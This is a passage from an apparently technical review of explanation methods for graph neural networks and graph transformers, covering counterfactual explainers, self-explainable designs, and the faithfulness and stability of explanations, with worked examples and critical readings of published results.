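$$G^* = \arg\min_{G'} \Delta(G, G') \quad \text{such that} \quad \Phi(G') \neq \Phi(G)$$

$\Phi$ is the trained network, $G'$ is a changed version of the graph $G$, and $\Delta$ measures the size of the change, for example the number of edges added or removed. If removing one citation changes the prediction for a paper from "biology" to "chemistry", that citation is the explanation. A graph may have several such explanations of equal size.

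*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) generates counterfactuals only by deleting edges. It uses gradients to learn a matrix that switches edges off, so as to change the predicted class with few deletions. On three common synthetic benchmarks, it found counterfactuals for most nodes with fewer than three deletions on average, and chose edges known to be relevant with at least 94% accuracy. Lucic's thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), measures the size of the change relative to the subgraph neighbourhood.

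For a global graph transformer, the smallest change may lie outside this neighbourhood, so a local search could return a larger change than necessary, or none. *Beyond Edge Deletion* perturbs the entire graph and all node features even when it explains a single node, so its search space fits global attention better. But a larger space makes it harder to establish that a change is the smallest. In Graphormer, deleting even one edge can alter many path lengths, so a one-edge counterfactual can still change much of the model's input.

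Deletions also can't explain a prediction that depends on something missing. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant in a social network. The rule approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so deleting edges can only move her further from approval, while adding a connection can change the decision.

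Counterfactual explanations that allow additions can still be unreliable. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, found that no method was best on all of validity, size, speed and quality. On four synthetic datasets, only 26% to 32% of the edits by two recent methods, RSGG-CE and GIST, touched the planted motif. The study covers graph neural networks in general and reports no separate results for graph transformers.

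Villia and colleagues treat this as a failure to find the important region, since they expect a change of class to require a change to the motif. But on BA-2motifs, their random search changed every prediction with a single edit, and about 40% of those edits didn't touch the motif, so the network's decisions were evidently sensitive to other edges. A counterfactual that exposes this sensitivity may be faithful to the network, even though someone who knows the intended rule would find it implausible.

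### ATEX-CF on a neighbour-attention model

ATEX-CF combines counterfactual search with adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that make a network fail. To explain the prediction for a node, it collects possible edges to delete from the area around the node, extending one step beyond the reach of the network's layers. It gets possible edges to add, including edges to distant nodes, from an attack method called GOttack.

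ATEX-CF gives each candidate edge a value between −1 and 1. It rounds values below −0.5 to a deletion, values above 0.5 to an addition, and the rest to no change. It then applies at most five edits, runs the network, and adjusts the unrounded values so that a few realistic edits change the predicted class. It calculates gradients as if the values had not been rounded. Finally, it tries undoing each edit and keeps only those needed for the new prediction.

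Additions contribute much of ATEX-CF's success. On Cora with a GCN, it changed 70% of predictions when additions and deletions counted equally against the budget. When a single addition exceeded the whole budget, so that only deletions were possible, the rate fell to 42%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a graph transformer with attention over neighbours, on a synthetic loan network of 1,000 nodes and 3,950 edges. The last two columns of the table are for this transformer. The misclassification rate is the share of predictions that a method changed. Plausibility has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It is high when the edits barely change the nodes' number of neighbours and local clustering.

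| Method | Misclassification, GCN | Misclassification, transformer | Mean edits | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| INDUCE | 0.18 | 0.02 | 3.57 | 0.29 |
| C2Explainer | 0.00 | 0.06 | 2.95 | **0.53** |
| CF² | 0.17 | 0.05 | 3.61 | 0.46 |
| NSEG | 0.18 | 0.07 | 3.89 | 0.44 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2.99 | 0.36 |
| PGExplainer | 0.10 | 0.39 | **1.66** | 0.45 |
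| Nettack | 0.34 | 0.32 | 5.00 | 0.22 |
| GOttack | 0.35 | 0.31 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| ATEX-CF | **0.68** | **0.44** | **1.66** | 0.50 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer don't normally search for counterfactuals, so for this comparison the researchers deleted edges in order of each method's scores until the prediction changed. Nettack and GOttack are attack methods.

ATEX-CF changed the most predictions on the transformer, but its lead over PGExplainer was only 0.05, and both needed 1.66 edits on average. The paper calls ATEX-CF's plausibility score of 0.50 the highest, although C2Explainer scored 0.53. That difference means little because it is within the variation between runs and the two averages cover different sets of nodes. The score includes only successful cases, and C2Explainer succeeded for 6% of nodes while ATEX-CF succeeded for 44%. ATEX-CF also has an advantage on this measure because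 its training objective includes the same penalties.

PGExplainer had nearly the worst rate on the GCN but ranked second on the transformer, while ATEX-CF's rate fell from 0.68 on the GCN to 0.44 on the transformer. A ranking on message-passing networks is therefore a poor guide even to performance on a transformer with local attention, the kind of transformer most similar to those networks.

The loan rule may contribute to the drop. Attention takes a weighted average over neighbours, so three identical neighbours give the same result as four. Unless the node features include the number of connections, the transformer may have trouble using that number and rely more on income, which editing edges can't change.

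### Why masks can fail with attention

CF-GNNExplainer has no results for the transformer or for GAT. According to Zhang and colleagues, applying it to attention models often made the mask optimisation unstable. They trace the problem to the softmax. In their account, the mask value $P_{ij}$ enters the attention score as

$$z_{ij} = s_{ij} + b\,\sigma(P_{ij})$$

where $s_{ij}$ comes from the node features and $b$ is a learned number. The gradient for the mask then contains the factor $\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. With ten similar neighbours, each weight is 0.1 and the factor is 0.09. With 1,000 nodes under global attention, it would be about 0.001, so the same approach would receive a far weaker signal.

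This explanation is probably incomplete, because a GCN also divides each neighbour's influence by a number that grows with the number of neighbours, and its masks still train well enough. Another problem is that setting the mask to zero in the formula removes only the added term and leaves $s_{ij}$ in place. If ten neighbours have equal scores and $b$ is 1, setting one edge's mask to zero lowers its weight from 0.10 to 0.04, whereas deleting the edge would lower it to zero. Gradient descent would then be optimising something other than the deletion that the mask is meant to represent.

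GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which also learn masks, changed 30% and 39% of the transformer's predictions. Their masks only had to rank the edges, which were then properly deleted in the test. Learned masks can therefore still be used with attention, although masking an edge should have the same effect on the network as deleting it.

ATEX-CF reduces the mismatch by adding or deleting whole edges whenever it runs the model. Extending it to global attention would require more than a longer list of candidate edits. In Graphormer, gradients can't pass through the shortest-path calculation, so a search would have to recalculate the paths and run the model for each candidate. That is feasible for the few bonds of a small molecule, but not for all pairs of nodes in a large graph.

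### Three explainers on GraphGPS

Few subgraph explainers have been tested on models with global attention. *Interpreting Graph Transformers for Long-Range Interactions*, a student project, notes that little research exists on explaining graph transformers. It compares three explainers and a dummy baseline on GraphGPS, which provides direct evidence but on a very small scale.

Its attention explainer rescales each layer's attention matrix to the range 0 to 1 and averages the matrices across layers. It then selects the nodes that the explained node attends to most. One version adds the shortest paths to those nodes, so that they form a connected subgraph even if they are far apart. Another version considers only direct neighbours.

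The integrated-gradients explainer scores edges by gradually increasing a mask over them from zero, while the positional encodings keep the graph's structure. GNNExplainer learns its usual mask.

One test used a single synthetic graph with 25 central nodes and ten attached house motifs. Integrated gradients and attention had the highest characterisation scores, which combine fidelity+ and fidelity−, at 65.06 and 50.32 out of 100. Integrated gradients also located the houses with the best precision, whereas the attention subgraphs overlapped poorly with them. GNNExplainer matched the motifs best on a GCN but did less well on GraphGPS. The other test used one graph made from an image, and the same two explainers also had the highest characterisation scores there.

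The project thinks the attention result suggests that an explanation can represent the model's decision without matching the expected answer. This is possible because the labels depend on a node's position in a house, which GraphGPS could infer from positional encodings or by comparing the node with others elsewhere in the graph. The relevant nodes might then lie outside the house, and a faithful explanation should overlap little with the house.

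But a score of 50.32 is weak support for this reading. If the attention subgraph alone always preserved the prediction, the score would correspond to a fidelity+ of only 0.34. The same score could also come from a subgraph whose removal always changes the prediction but which preserves the prediction on its own only about a third of the time. That subgraph might score well because removing it damages the graph, not because it contains the information the model used. The two fidelity values would distinguish these cases.

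Adding shortest paths to the subgraph could also affect the result, because it brings in edges that did not receive high attention weights. These edges can lower the overlap with the house while making removal of the subgraph more disruptive. A fair comparison would give every explainer the same number of edges and include random subgraphs built from shortest paths in the same way.

Because edge weights act only on the message-passing branch of GraphGPS, integrated gradients can also miss an interaction that passes through global attention. If the fidelity test masks edges in the same way, it misses the same interactions and favours explanations of the local branch. The better score for integrated gradients would then show only that it found the important messages in the local branch.

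The project concludes that its explainers capture long-range interactions. The house graph can't show this because the known evidence for each label is local, and one image graph is too little to generalise from. A stronger test would plant two distant motifs that determine the label only in combination, confirm that the network has learned to use both, and then check whether an explainer recovers them.

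## Graph transformers that produce their own explanations

GNNExplainer and similar methods explain a network after someone has trained it. Researchers can instead train a network that computes an explanation first and bases its prediction on it. In a common design, an extractor $e$ selects a subgraph and a classifier $g$ makes the prediction from it:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

Here, the subgraph is a step in the calculation, so in principle the explanation shows exactly what the classifier used, whereas a separate explainer can pick the wrong subgraph without affecting the prediction. In *Self-Explainable Graph Transformer for Link Sign Prediction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a similar reason for their model, SE-SGformer, arguing that explanations added after training may misrepresent the model because they don't come directly from it. However, SE-SGformer explains an edge by comparing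 it with other edges rather than by selecting a subgraph.

### SE-SGformer: explaining the sign of an edge

SE-SGformer predicts whether an edge in a signed graph is positive or negative. In the Bitcoin-Alpha dataset, for example, nodes are users of a Bitcoin trading site, and edges record whether one user trusts or distrusts another.

A one-layer transformer with global attention first computes a vector for every node. Three encodings provide the graph's structure. The first adds learned vectors to each node that depend on its numbers of positive and negative edges. The other two change the attention scores:

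$$A_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \hat{A}_{ij} + b_{ij}$$

$\hat{A}_{ij}$ has the same sign as the edge between the two nodes, and is zero if there is no edge. The last term, $b_{ij}$, comes from random walks. If a walk passes through both nodes, their signed distance is the number of steps between them multiplied by the signs of the edges along the way. For example, if one user trusts a second, who distrusts a third, a walk through them in that order gives the first and third a signed distance of −2. The encoding multiplies the inverse, −0.5, by a learned weight. Several walks can capture several routes between two nodes, whereas Graphormer's distance bias uses only the shortest path. Replacing the walks with shortest paths lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 5.0 points on three datasets.

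SE-SGformer then predicts an edge's sign by comparing distances between node vectors, whereas most networks would pass the two nodes' vectors to a neural classifier. To predict the edge from node $i$ to node $j$, it samples up to 200 of node $i$'s positive neighbours and keeps the 40 whose vectors are nearest to node $i$'s. It also samples negative neighbours and keeps the 40 farthest. If the median distance from node $i$ is 1.0 for the positive group and 3.0 for the negative group, and node $j$ is 1.6 away, the prediction is positive because 1.6 is closer to 1.0.

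The user sees these neighbours and distances. In one example from Bitcoin-Alpha, the distance between users 70 and 277 was closer to the median for user 70's positive neighbours, so the model correctly predicted a positive edge.

This explanation accurately describes the final step, but it may list "distrusted" users whom the person never rated. More than 80% of the nodes in Bitcoin-Alpha have no negative neighbours, so the model fills the negative group with nodes that a random-walk algorithm infers to be negative. The explanation also doesn't show why two vectors are close. Global attention lets every node influence them, so finding the edges responsible would still require an attribution method.

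### SE-SGformer's scores

Li and colleagues compared SE-SGformer with six other models. GCN and GAT ignore the signs of edges, SGCN, SNEA and SGCL are graph networks for signed graphs, and SIGformer is a graph transformer for recommendations. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column, calculated from the datasets' edge counts, is the share of edges with the more common sign.

| Dataset | SE-SGformer | Best baseline | SIGformer | More common sign |
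|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-music | **79.20** | 78.26 (SGCL) | 58.64 | 80.3 |
| Epinions | 72.84 | **86.97** (SGCN) | 57.07 | 72.8 |
| KuaiRand | 56.89 | **62.85** (SGCN) | 61.40 | 55.7 |
| KuaiRec | **85.60** | 85.11 (SGCN) | 61.31 | 85.6 |
| WikiRfa | **79.99** | 78.69 (SGCN) | 65.60 | 78.3 |
| WikiElec | **80.63** | 79.63 (SGCL) | 65.74 | 78.5 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | **90.03** | 88.22 (SGCN) | 80.30 | 90.0 |
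| Bitcoin-Alpha | **89.88** | 87.96 (SGCN) | 73.82 | 93.6 |

SE-SGformer beat all the baselines on six datasets, by 0.5 to 1.9 points, but was 14 points behind SGCN on Epinions. If the test edges have the same mix of signs as the full datasets, always guessing the more common sign would do as well as SE-SGformer on three datasets and better on two. SE-SGformer's largest advantage over this guess is 2.2 points. The accuracy figures therefore don't show that the distance rule can tell positive edges from negative ones. A model that almost always predicted the same sign could still list 80 neighbours for every edge. Reporting accuracy separately for positive and negative edges would show whether the rule can distinguish them.

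The explanation score, precision@40, is the share of the selected neighbours that also appear in a reference list. SE-SGformer scored 94.5% on Bitcoin-Alpha, compared with 55.4% for the best baseline (SNEA). It scored 75.2% on Bitcoin-OTC, where the best baseline (SGCN) scored 57.3%, and 76.1% on Amazon-music, where the best baseline (SGCL) scored 61.7%.

However, Li and colleagues built the reference lists by taking the nodes whose vectors were nearest to and farthest from each node's vector. The score therefore compares one selection based on vector distances with another. It can show that the vectors place positive neighbours close together, but not that the selected neighbours are faithful to the model or make sense to people.

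### Selecting a subgraph during training

Other graph transformers select a subgraph during training, but mainly to improve their predictions. *Invariant Graph Transformer for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOODFormer, a model for cases where the test graphs differ from the training graphs. GOODFormer is designed to separate the part of a graph that reliably determines the label from the part that merely correlates with it in the training data.

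GOODFormer converts its attention scores $E$ into a mask and splits the list of connections $A$ in two:

$$M = \sigma(E), \qquad A_c = M \odot A, \qquad A_s = (1 - M) \odot A$$

An edge with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.88 in the selected subgraph $A_c$ and 0.12 in the remainder $A_s$. During training, the model combines each selected subgraph with different remainders and learns to keep the loss low and steady across these combinations. After training, only the branch for the selected subgraph makes the prediction.

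GOODFormer reached 82% accuracy on synthetic graphs where a motif determines the label and the rest of the graph is of an unfamiliar type, compared with 46% for GraphGPS and 71% for the best competing method. GOODFormer's accuracy varied widely over three training runs (±17 points).

Liao and colleagues tested the selected subgraphs only on this synthetic dataset. About 70% of GOODFormer's ten top-ranked edges belonged to the motif, compared with 40% for GSAT, the best of three message-passing models. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the main text reports no test that removes the selected subgraph or changes the rest of the graph, so whether the model relies on that subgraph remains untested.

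*Graph Transformer for Recommendation* (2023) also selects a subgraph, called a rationale, from a graph of users and the items they interacted with. The rationale is meant to guide training by filtering out noisy interactions, not to explain individual recommendations.

### How hidden parts can affect the prediction

The argument that built-in explanations are faithful assumes that the classifier receives only the explanation. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, warn that having a separate component for contributions doesn't guarantee that the contributions are meaningful. In an early test of graph networks, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) found limitations in both the models and the metrics. According to Azzolin and colleagues, who compared faithfulness metrics in 2025,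 that test suggested that some classifiers were more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

The 2025 study identifies four ways the rest of the graph can still influence the classifier. The classifier may receive node vectors the extractor has already computed from the whole graph, instead of the original features. Edges with low scores may still carry information. The readout may include nodes outside the explanation. The classifier may also exchange information between nodes that are not neighbours, which global attention does by design.

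GOODFormer's equations allow all four routes. Two GraphGPS layers process the whole graph before the selection, the mask never reaches exactly zero, the equations don't restrict the readout to the selected nodes, and attention connects all pairs. The positional encodings provide a fifth route, because GOODFormer trains the encoder for the selected subgraph to reproduce the Laplacian encodings of the whole graph. The design therefore doesn't prevent the hidden parts from affecting predictions, though this doesn't prove that they do.

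Azzolin and colleagues tried to close these routes in message-passing models. Restricting the readout to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons and left it unchanged in four. Setting low scores to exactly zero raised the faithfulness of one model, RAGE, from 33 to 46 out of 100 on a molecular dataset, but reduced GSAT's accuracy on a motif dataset from 92% to 53%. In a graph transformer, preventing distant nodes from exchanging information would also remove the main reason for using global attention.

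Closing all four routes still wouldn't guarantee faithfulness, because a change to an irrelevant part of the graph may lead the extractor to select a different subgraph, which can change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that building networks that are truly faithful by design remains a challenge for future work.

### Correct predictions from uninformative subgraphs

An extractor can also pass the answer to the classifier through its choice of subgraph. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, using graphs of red and blue nodes. The label is 1 if a graph has more blue nodes than red and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which do not affect the label.

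The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node if not. The classifier then outputs 1 for violet and 0 for green. Every prediction is correct, and the classifier uses only the selected node, but the explanation leaves out the red and blue nodes that determined the answer. The paper proves that such solutions can be optimal for five self-explainable designs, including GSAT.

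Misleading explanations also arise in ordinary training. On digit images converted to graphs, SMGNN reached 87% accuracy while highlighting background patches, whereas GSAT highlighted the digits and reached 95%. Developers can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. When the researchers trained GSAT to highlight irrelevant atoms on MUTAG, its highlights closely matched the chosen atoms, and its accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%. A developer could use the same technique to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute, such as a loan applicant's ethnicity.

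Common fidelity tests can miss the problem. Suppose a graph has eight red and six blue nodes, so the model selects the green node and predicts 0. Deleting everything else leaves a tie at zero, so the model selects green again and the explanation appears sufficient. The proposed alternative, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), also tries partial deletions and records the largest change in the output:

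$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $R$ is the explanation and $G'$ is any part of the graph that contains it. Deleting three red nodes leaves five red and six blue nodes, which changes the prediction to 1 and shows that the explanation is unreliable.

In practice, EST tries only a limited number of deletions. On MUTAG, it rejected 94% to 97% of the explanations that the researchers had deliberately made misleading, while fidelity+ rejected 4% or 5%. EST rejected only about half of such explanations on the coloured graphs. It can also wrongly reject a faithful explanation if a reduced graph is unlike the graphs the model was trained on, and it can't detect irrelevant parts added to a sufficient explanation.

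The experiments did not include graph transformers. But the trick with the coloured nodes doesn't depend on message passing, and global attention could make it easier, because in the first layer even an isolated green node can attend to every red and blue node.

Some predictions are also hard to explain with any small subgraph. For example, "more blue nodes than red" is a simple rule, but a subgraph that shows it would have to include most of the graph. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) therefore combines a subgraph-based network with a second channel that learns readable rules. This made the subgraph explanations considerably more faithful on a synthetic dataset where the rule channel was useful. The networks it extends, SMGNN and GSAT, are again not graph transformers.

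### Contributions that add up exactly

Another approach avoids selecting a subgraph and instead makes the whole network easy to decompose. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace the usual linear steps and activation functions with a B-cos transform:

$$y = \lVert x \rVert \, |\cos(x, w)|^{B} \, \mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x, w)) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\, w \cdot x$$

The weight vector $w$ has length one, so the output is large only if the input $x$ is large and points in a similar direction. For a given input, the cosine between $x$ and $w$ is fixed, so the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries. The same is true of the whole network if it combines neighbours by adding their vectors. The contributions of the individual nodes then add up exactly to the output.

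In tests on message-passing networks, the nodes with the largest contributions overlapped more with the known answer than those picked by integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and GSAT on all three datasets. On a chemical dataset, the overlap was 0.96, compared with 0.83 for integrated gradients. The new design lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.72 on one molecular dataset and from 0.79 to 0.73 on another, but raised it from 0.86 to 0.93 on digit graphs.

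Groß and colleagues measured only plausibility, because they consider the explanations faithful by construction. But contributions that add up exactly to the output don't show what would happen if a node were absent. Suppose $B$ is 2, $w$ is (1, 0), and two neighbours send the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their sum has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with $w$, so the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The explanation attributes all 1.8 to the first neighbour and 0 to the second. Yet removing the second neighbour would raise the output to 3, because the remaining vector points along $w$. The second neighbour lowers the output by lowering the cosine, which the explanation treats as fixed.

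B-cos versions of vision transformers and language models already exist, so the approach can work with attention. For graphs, Groß and colleagues leave attention to future work. Like the repaired version of LRP, an exact decomposition of Graphormer that treated the attention weights as fixed would give no direct score to path lengths or bonds.

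## Whether explanations stay the same

An explanation can change because the explainer makes random choices, retraining has changed the model, the input is slightly different, or an attacker has altered the input. If two runs of an explainer disagree about the same model and input, the disagreement can't come from the model. After retraining, both explanations may be right, because the two models may use different evidence. Most measurements of these changes come from message-passing networks. In graph transformers, explanations can also change with the order of the nodes and the arbitrary signs of Laplacian eigenvectors.

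### Two measures of stability

The usual measure, and the one in *GNNX-BENCH*, is the overlap between the top-ranked edges of two explanations. It works like the overlap with a planted motif: the number of edges in both sets, divided by the number in either. Rank correlation instead compares the positions of all $n$ edges, where $d_i$ is the number of places that edge $i$ has moved:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

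Suppose one run ranks six edges in the order A, B, C, D, E, F and another ranks them B, A, D, C, E, F. The top three are A, B and C in the first run and A, B and D in the second. These two sets share two of the four edges that appear in either, so the overlap is 0.5. Across the full rankings, four edges move one place each, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. A chemist who sees only the three highlighted bonds would notice a considerable change, although the rankings are nearly the same.

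Overlap also depends on the size of the graph. Two random choices of three edges from six have an average overlap of about 0.37, so an overlap of 0.5 is not much above chance on a small molecule, but it would be far above chance on a graph with thousands of edges.

### Random choices in the explainer

Gradient methods and LRP give the same scores every time for a fixed model and input. GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, so its results can vary between runs. *GNNX-BENCH* notes that a learned explainer gives dissimilar explanations of the same model when started from different seeds.

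*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measured how much explanations differ between runs on Tree-Grid, a synthetic benchmark. The average distance between the top six edges of different runs was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. If the distance counts the edges that appear in only one of the two explanations, about two of GNNExplainer's six edges changed between runs, an overlap of 0.46. An extra training term that aligns the network's internal vectors reduced the distances to 2.21 and 0.13, respectively.

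A much larger benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It used eight explainers to generate about two million explanations for two-layer GCNs and GATs on ten classification and regression tasks for nodes and edges. GNNExplainer's edge scores had a stability of 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

The difference probably comes from the measure. Nerini and colleagues scale each list of edge scores to length one and calculate

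$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert}{2}$$

If all scores are positive, this measure can't fall below 0.29, and two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would get about 0.65. It also barely changes when similar scores switch order. If four edges score 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 in one run and the reverse in the next, the stability is 0.98, even though the two runs have no top-two edges in common and their rank correlation is −1. The highlighted subgraph can therefore change a lot even when the stability is 0.96.

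The benchmark also measures pertinence, a form of faithfulness. It removes edges or replaces features in the explanation's order and compares the effect with that of random orders. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explanation's order has lowered the output more than random orders have. The table gives the lowest and highest averages over the four types of task.

| Explainer | Edge stability | Edge pertinence | Feature pertinence |
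|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.78–0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.77–0.94 |
| Deconvolution | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 | 0.56–0.63 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 | 0.57–0.63 |
| LRP | 1.00 | 0.58–0.75 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.61 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.96–0.99 | 0.48–0.60 | 0.60–0.90 |
| GraphMask | 0.80–0.89 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.31–0.61 |

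Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are variants of the gradient method, and GraphMask learns which messages a network can do without. Six of the eight explainers are perfectly stable simply because they involve no random choices. Saliency is one of them, but its feature rankings were hardly better than random orders. Nerini and colleagues say that several widely used methods severely lack pertinence. They recommend input × gradient, which did well throughout, as the default.

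A pertinence below 0.5 doesn't always mean an explanation is worse than random, because ties count against it. The benchmark excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX, partly because explainers had to handle every type of task.

These findings extend only partly to global attention. On a graph transformer, input × gradient would still give repeatable scores, and GNNExplainer would still start from a random mask. But how much GNNExplainer's results would vary is unknown, and pertinence depends on the model, so the rankings in the table may not hold.

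### Retrained models

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (2026), Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov tested GNNExplainer on a task where theory suggests an answer. They trained GCNs, GATs and GINs to distinguish two kinds of 300-node random graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs have randomly placed edges, while Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, with new nodes more likely to connect to nodes that already have many neighbours. Each node had four features: degree (its number of neighbours), average degree of its neighbours, clustering coefficient and core number, which measures how densely connected its surroundings are.

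Every model classified the graphs perfectly, but GNNExplainer's feature scores changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the internal vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient consistently scored low. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to matter most because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions, but core number and the neighbours' average degree often scored as high or higher. The scores also varied in a harder task based on four real networks.

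These scores may be more reasonable than they seem. In the usual construction of a Barabási–Albert graph, each new node links to a fixed number of existing nodes. If that number is three, practically every node has a core number of 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density, about 6% of nodes have two neighbours or fewer, so their core number is at most 2. A network could therefore separate the classes by core number alone, and a faithful explanation of that network would rank core number first.

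The cause of the variation is also unclear. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that a new seed may have led the model to a different solution, GNNExplainer to a different mask, or both. A better design would be to retrain the model several times and run the explainer several times on each copy. If, for example, explanations overlapped by 0.9 for the same copy and 0.4 between copies, most of the variation would come from the models. Removing the edges highlighted for one copy from the input of another would then show whether the copies rely on different evidence.

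*GRAFT* (2026) also found large differences between architectures. It identifies the node features that a model relies on overall, rather than for a single prediction. Across retrained models, the selected features overlapped by 0.90 for GCNs on Cora and 1.00 for GINs on Squirrel, but only 0.11 for GATs on CiteSeer. Averaged over architectures, the overlap was 0.43 on Cora and 0.37 on Squirrel. By comparison, choosing the most frequent features without using the model always gives an overlap of 1.00.

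### Ligandformer's attention maps

Few studies have retrained models to test whether global attention stays the same. El and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy can have very different attention patterns, and a study of GraphCAM compared its tissue maps across training folds. *LIGANDFORMER* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes the most explicit claim of stability. It presents a model that predicts properties of molecules and describes the model's attention maps as robust.

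Ligandformer has three blocks, each combining message passing with attention among all atoms. An atom's score in each block is its average weight in that block's attention matrix. The final map colours each atom by its average score across the blocks.

To test robustness, Guo and colleagues trained the model twice on 1,311 solubility records, from different random starts. In their figure, the maps of individual blocks differed between the two rounds, but the averaged maps remained "the same in general". They don't report an overlap or rank correlation, further training rounds, or the same test on their other two datasets, which cover cell permeability and mutagenicity. The code and data are public, so others could repeat the test.

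Averaging may explain much of the similarity. Suppose the three blocks give three atoms the scores (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The average is 1/3 for every atom. If retraining puts the three patterns in a different order, the final map stays the same even though the scores within blocks have changed. Averaging also partly cancels random differences between blocks, whether or not the map is related to the prediction.

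Comparing the maps with those from untrained copies of the model would make the claim more convincing, because it would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture and the molecule. Comparing maps for different properties of the same molecule would also help. If the solubility and mutagenicity maps were also generally the same, their stability would be of little use to a chemist.

### Small changes to the input

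If a small change to a graph doesn't affect the model's reasoning, the explanation should usually stay similar. *GNNX-BENCH* added and deleted a few edges, using a GCN as the base model, and found stability problems in every explainer it tested. The same change may not be small for a graph transformer, because one new edge can shorten many paths and alter every node's positional encoding.

Another test is to feed a self-explainable network its own explanation as a new input and check whether it selects the same edges. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies message-passing networks that often select different edges on this second pass. On BA-2motifs, the planted motif's edges mostly kept their scores, and the changes were concentrated among some of the other edges. Tai and colleagues suggest that the scores of some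 edges depend on stable features, while the scores of others depend on the surrounding messages, which change when the explanation replaces the full graph.

They use this difference to correct the explanation. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are an edge's scores on the two passes, the corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.4, while an edge that stays at 0.7 keeps its score and moves ahead of it. This improved agreement with the known answers and added only about 4% to 6% to the computing time.

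The correction treats unstable edges as unimportant, but they can be important. When Tai and colleagues strongly penalised large explanations, the motif's own edges became unstable too, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. With global attention, an edge's surroundings include the whole graph, so a second pass could change even more scores, though they didn't test this.

### Node order

Renumbering a molecule's atoms doesn't change the molecule. In a standard graph transformer, it only reorders the rows and columns of the attention matrices, so every atom keeps its explanation. *Best of Both Worlds* (2024) contrasts such transformers with causal sequence models, in which each token receives information only from earlier ones, so the order can change the result.

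Turning a graph into tokens can also introduce an order. Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Tokenization*, compare three kinds of token. Tokens based on eigenvectors or random walks move with their nodes when the nodes are renumbered, but tokens based on adjacency rows don't. An adjacency row marks a node's neighbours with 1s and all other nodes with 0s. If the methyl carbon of acetic acid is atom 1 and the carboxyl carbon is atom 2, the methyl carbon's row is (0, 1, 0, 0). Swapping the two numbers changes it to (1, 0, 0, 0). The network then receives a different vector for the same atom and may give a different prediction and explanation.

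Other models turn the graph into a sequence by walking through it. *Graph Tokenization for Bridging Graphs and Transformers* (2026) points out that the result can depend on how the computer stores each node's neighbours. Language models that read a description of the graph have a similar problem. *GraphSOS* (2025) gives an example in which GraphGPT, a language model trained on graph data, classified a node from Cora differently when the same features and edges appeared in another order.

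These examples concern predictions, but when a prediction changes, its explanation usually changes too. A simple check is to renumber the nodes at random, rerun the explanation method, and convert the scores back to the original numbering before comparing them.

### Eigenvectors with arbitrary signs

Laplacian eigenvectors don't depend on the numbering of the nodes, but each can have either sign. Suppose a network's output includes the term $0.2p$, where $p$ is one coordinate of an atom's positional encoding. If $p = 0.5$, gradient × input gives the coordinate a score of 0.1. If the software returns the eigenvector with the opposite sign, $p$ becomes −0.5 and the score becomes −0.1. The coordinate now seems to count against the prediction, although the molecule is the same.

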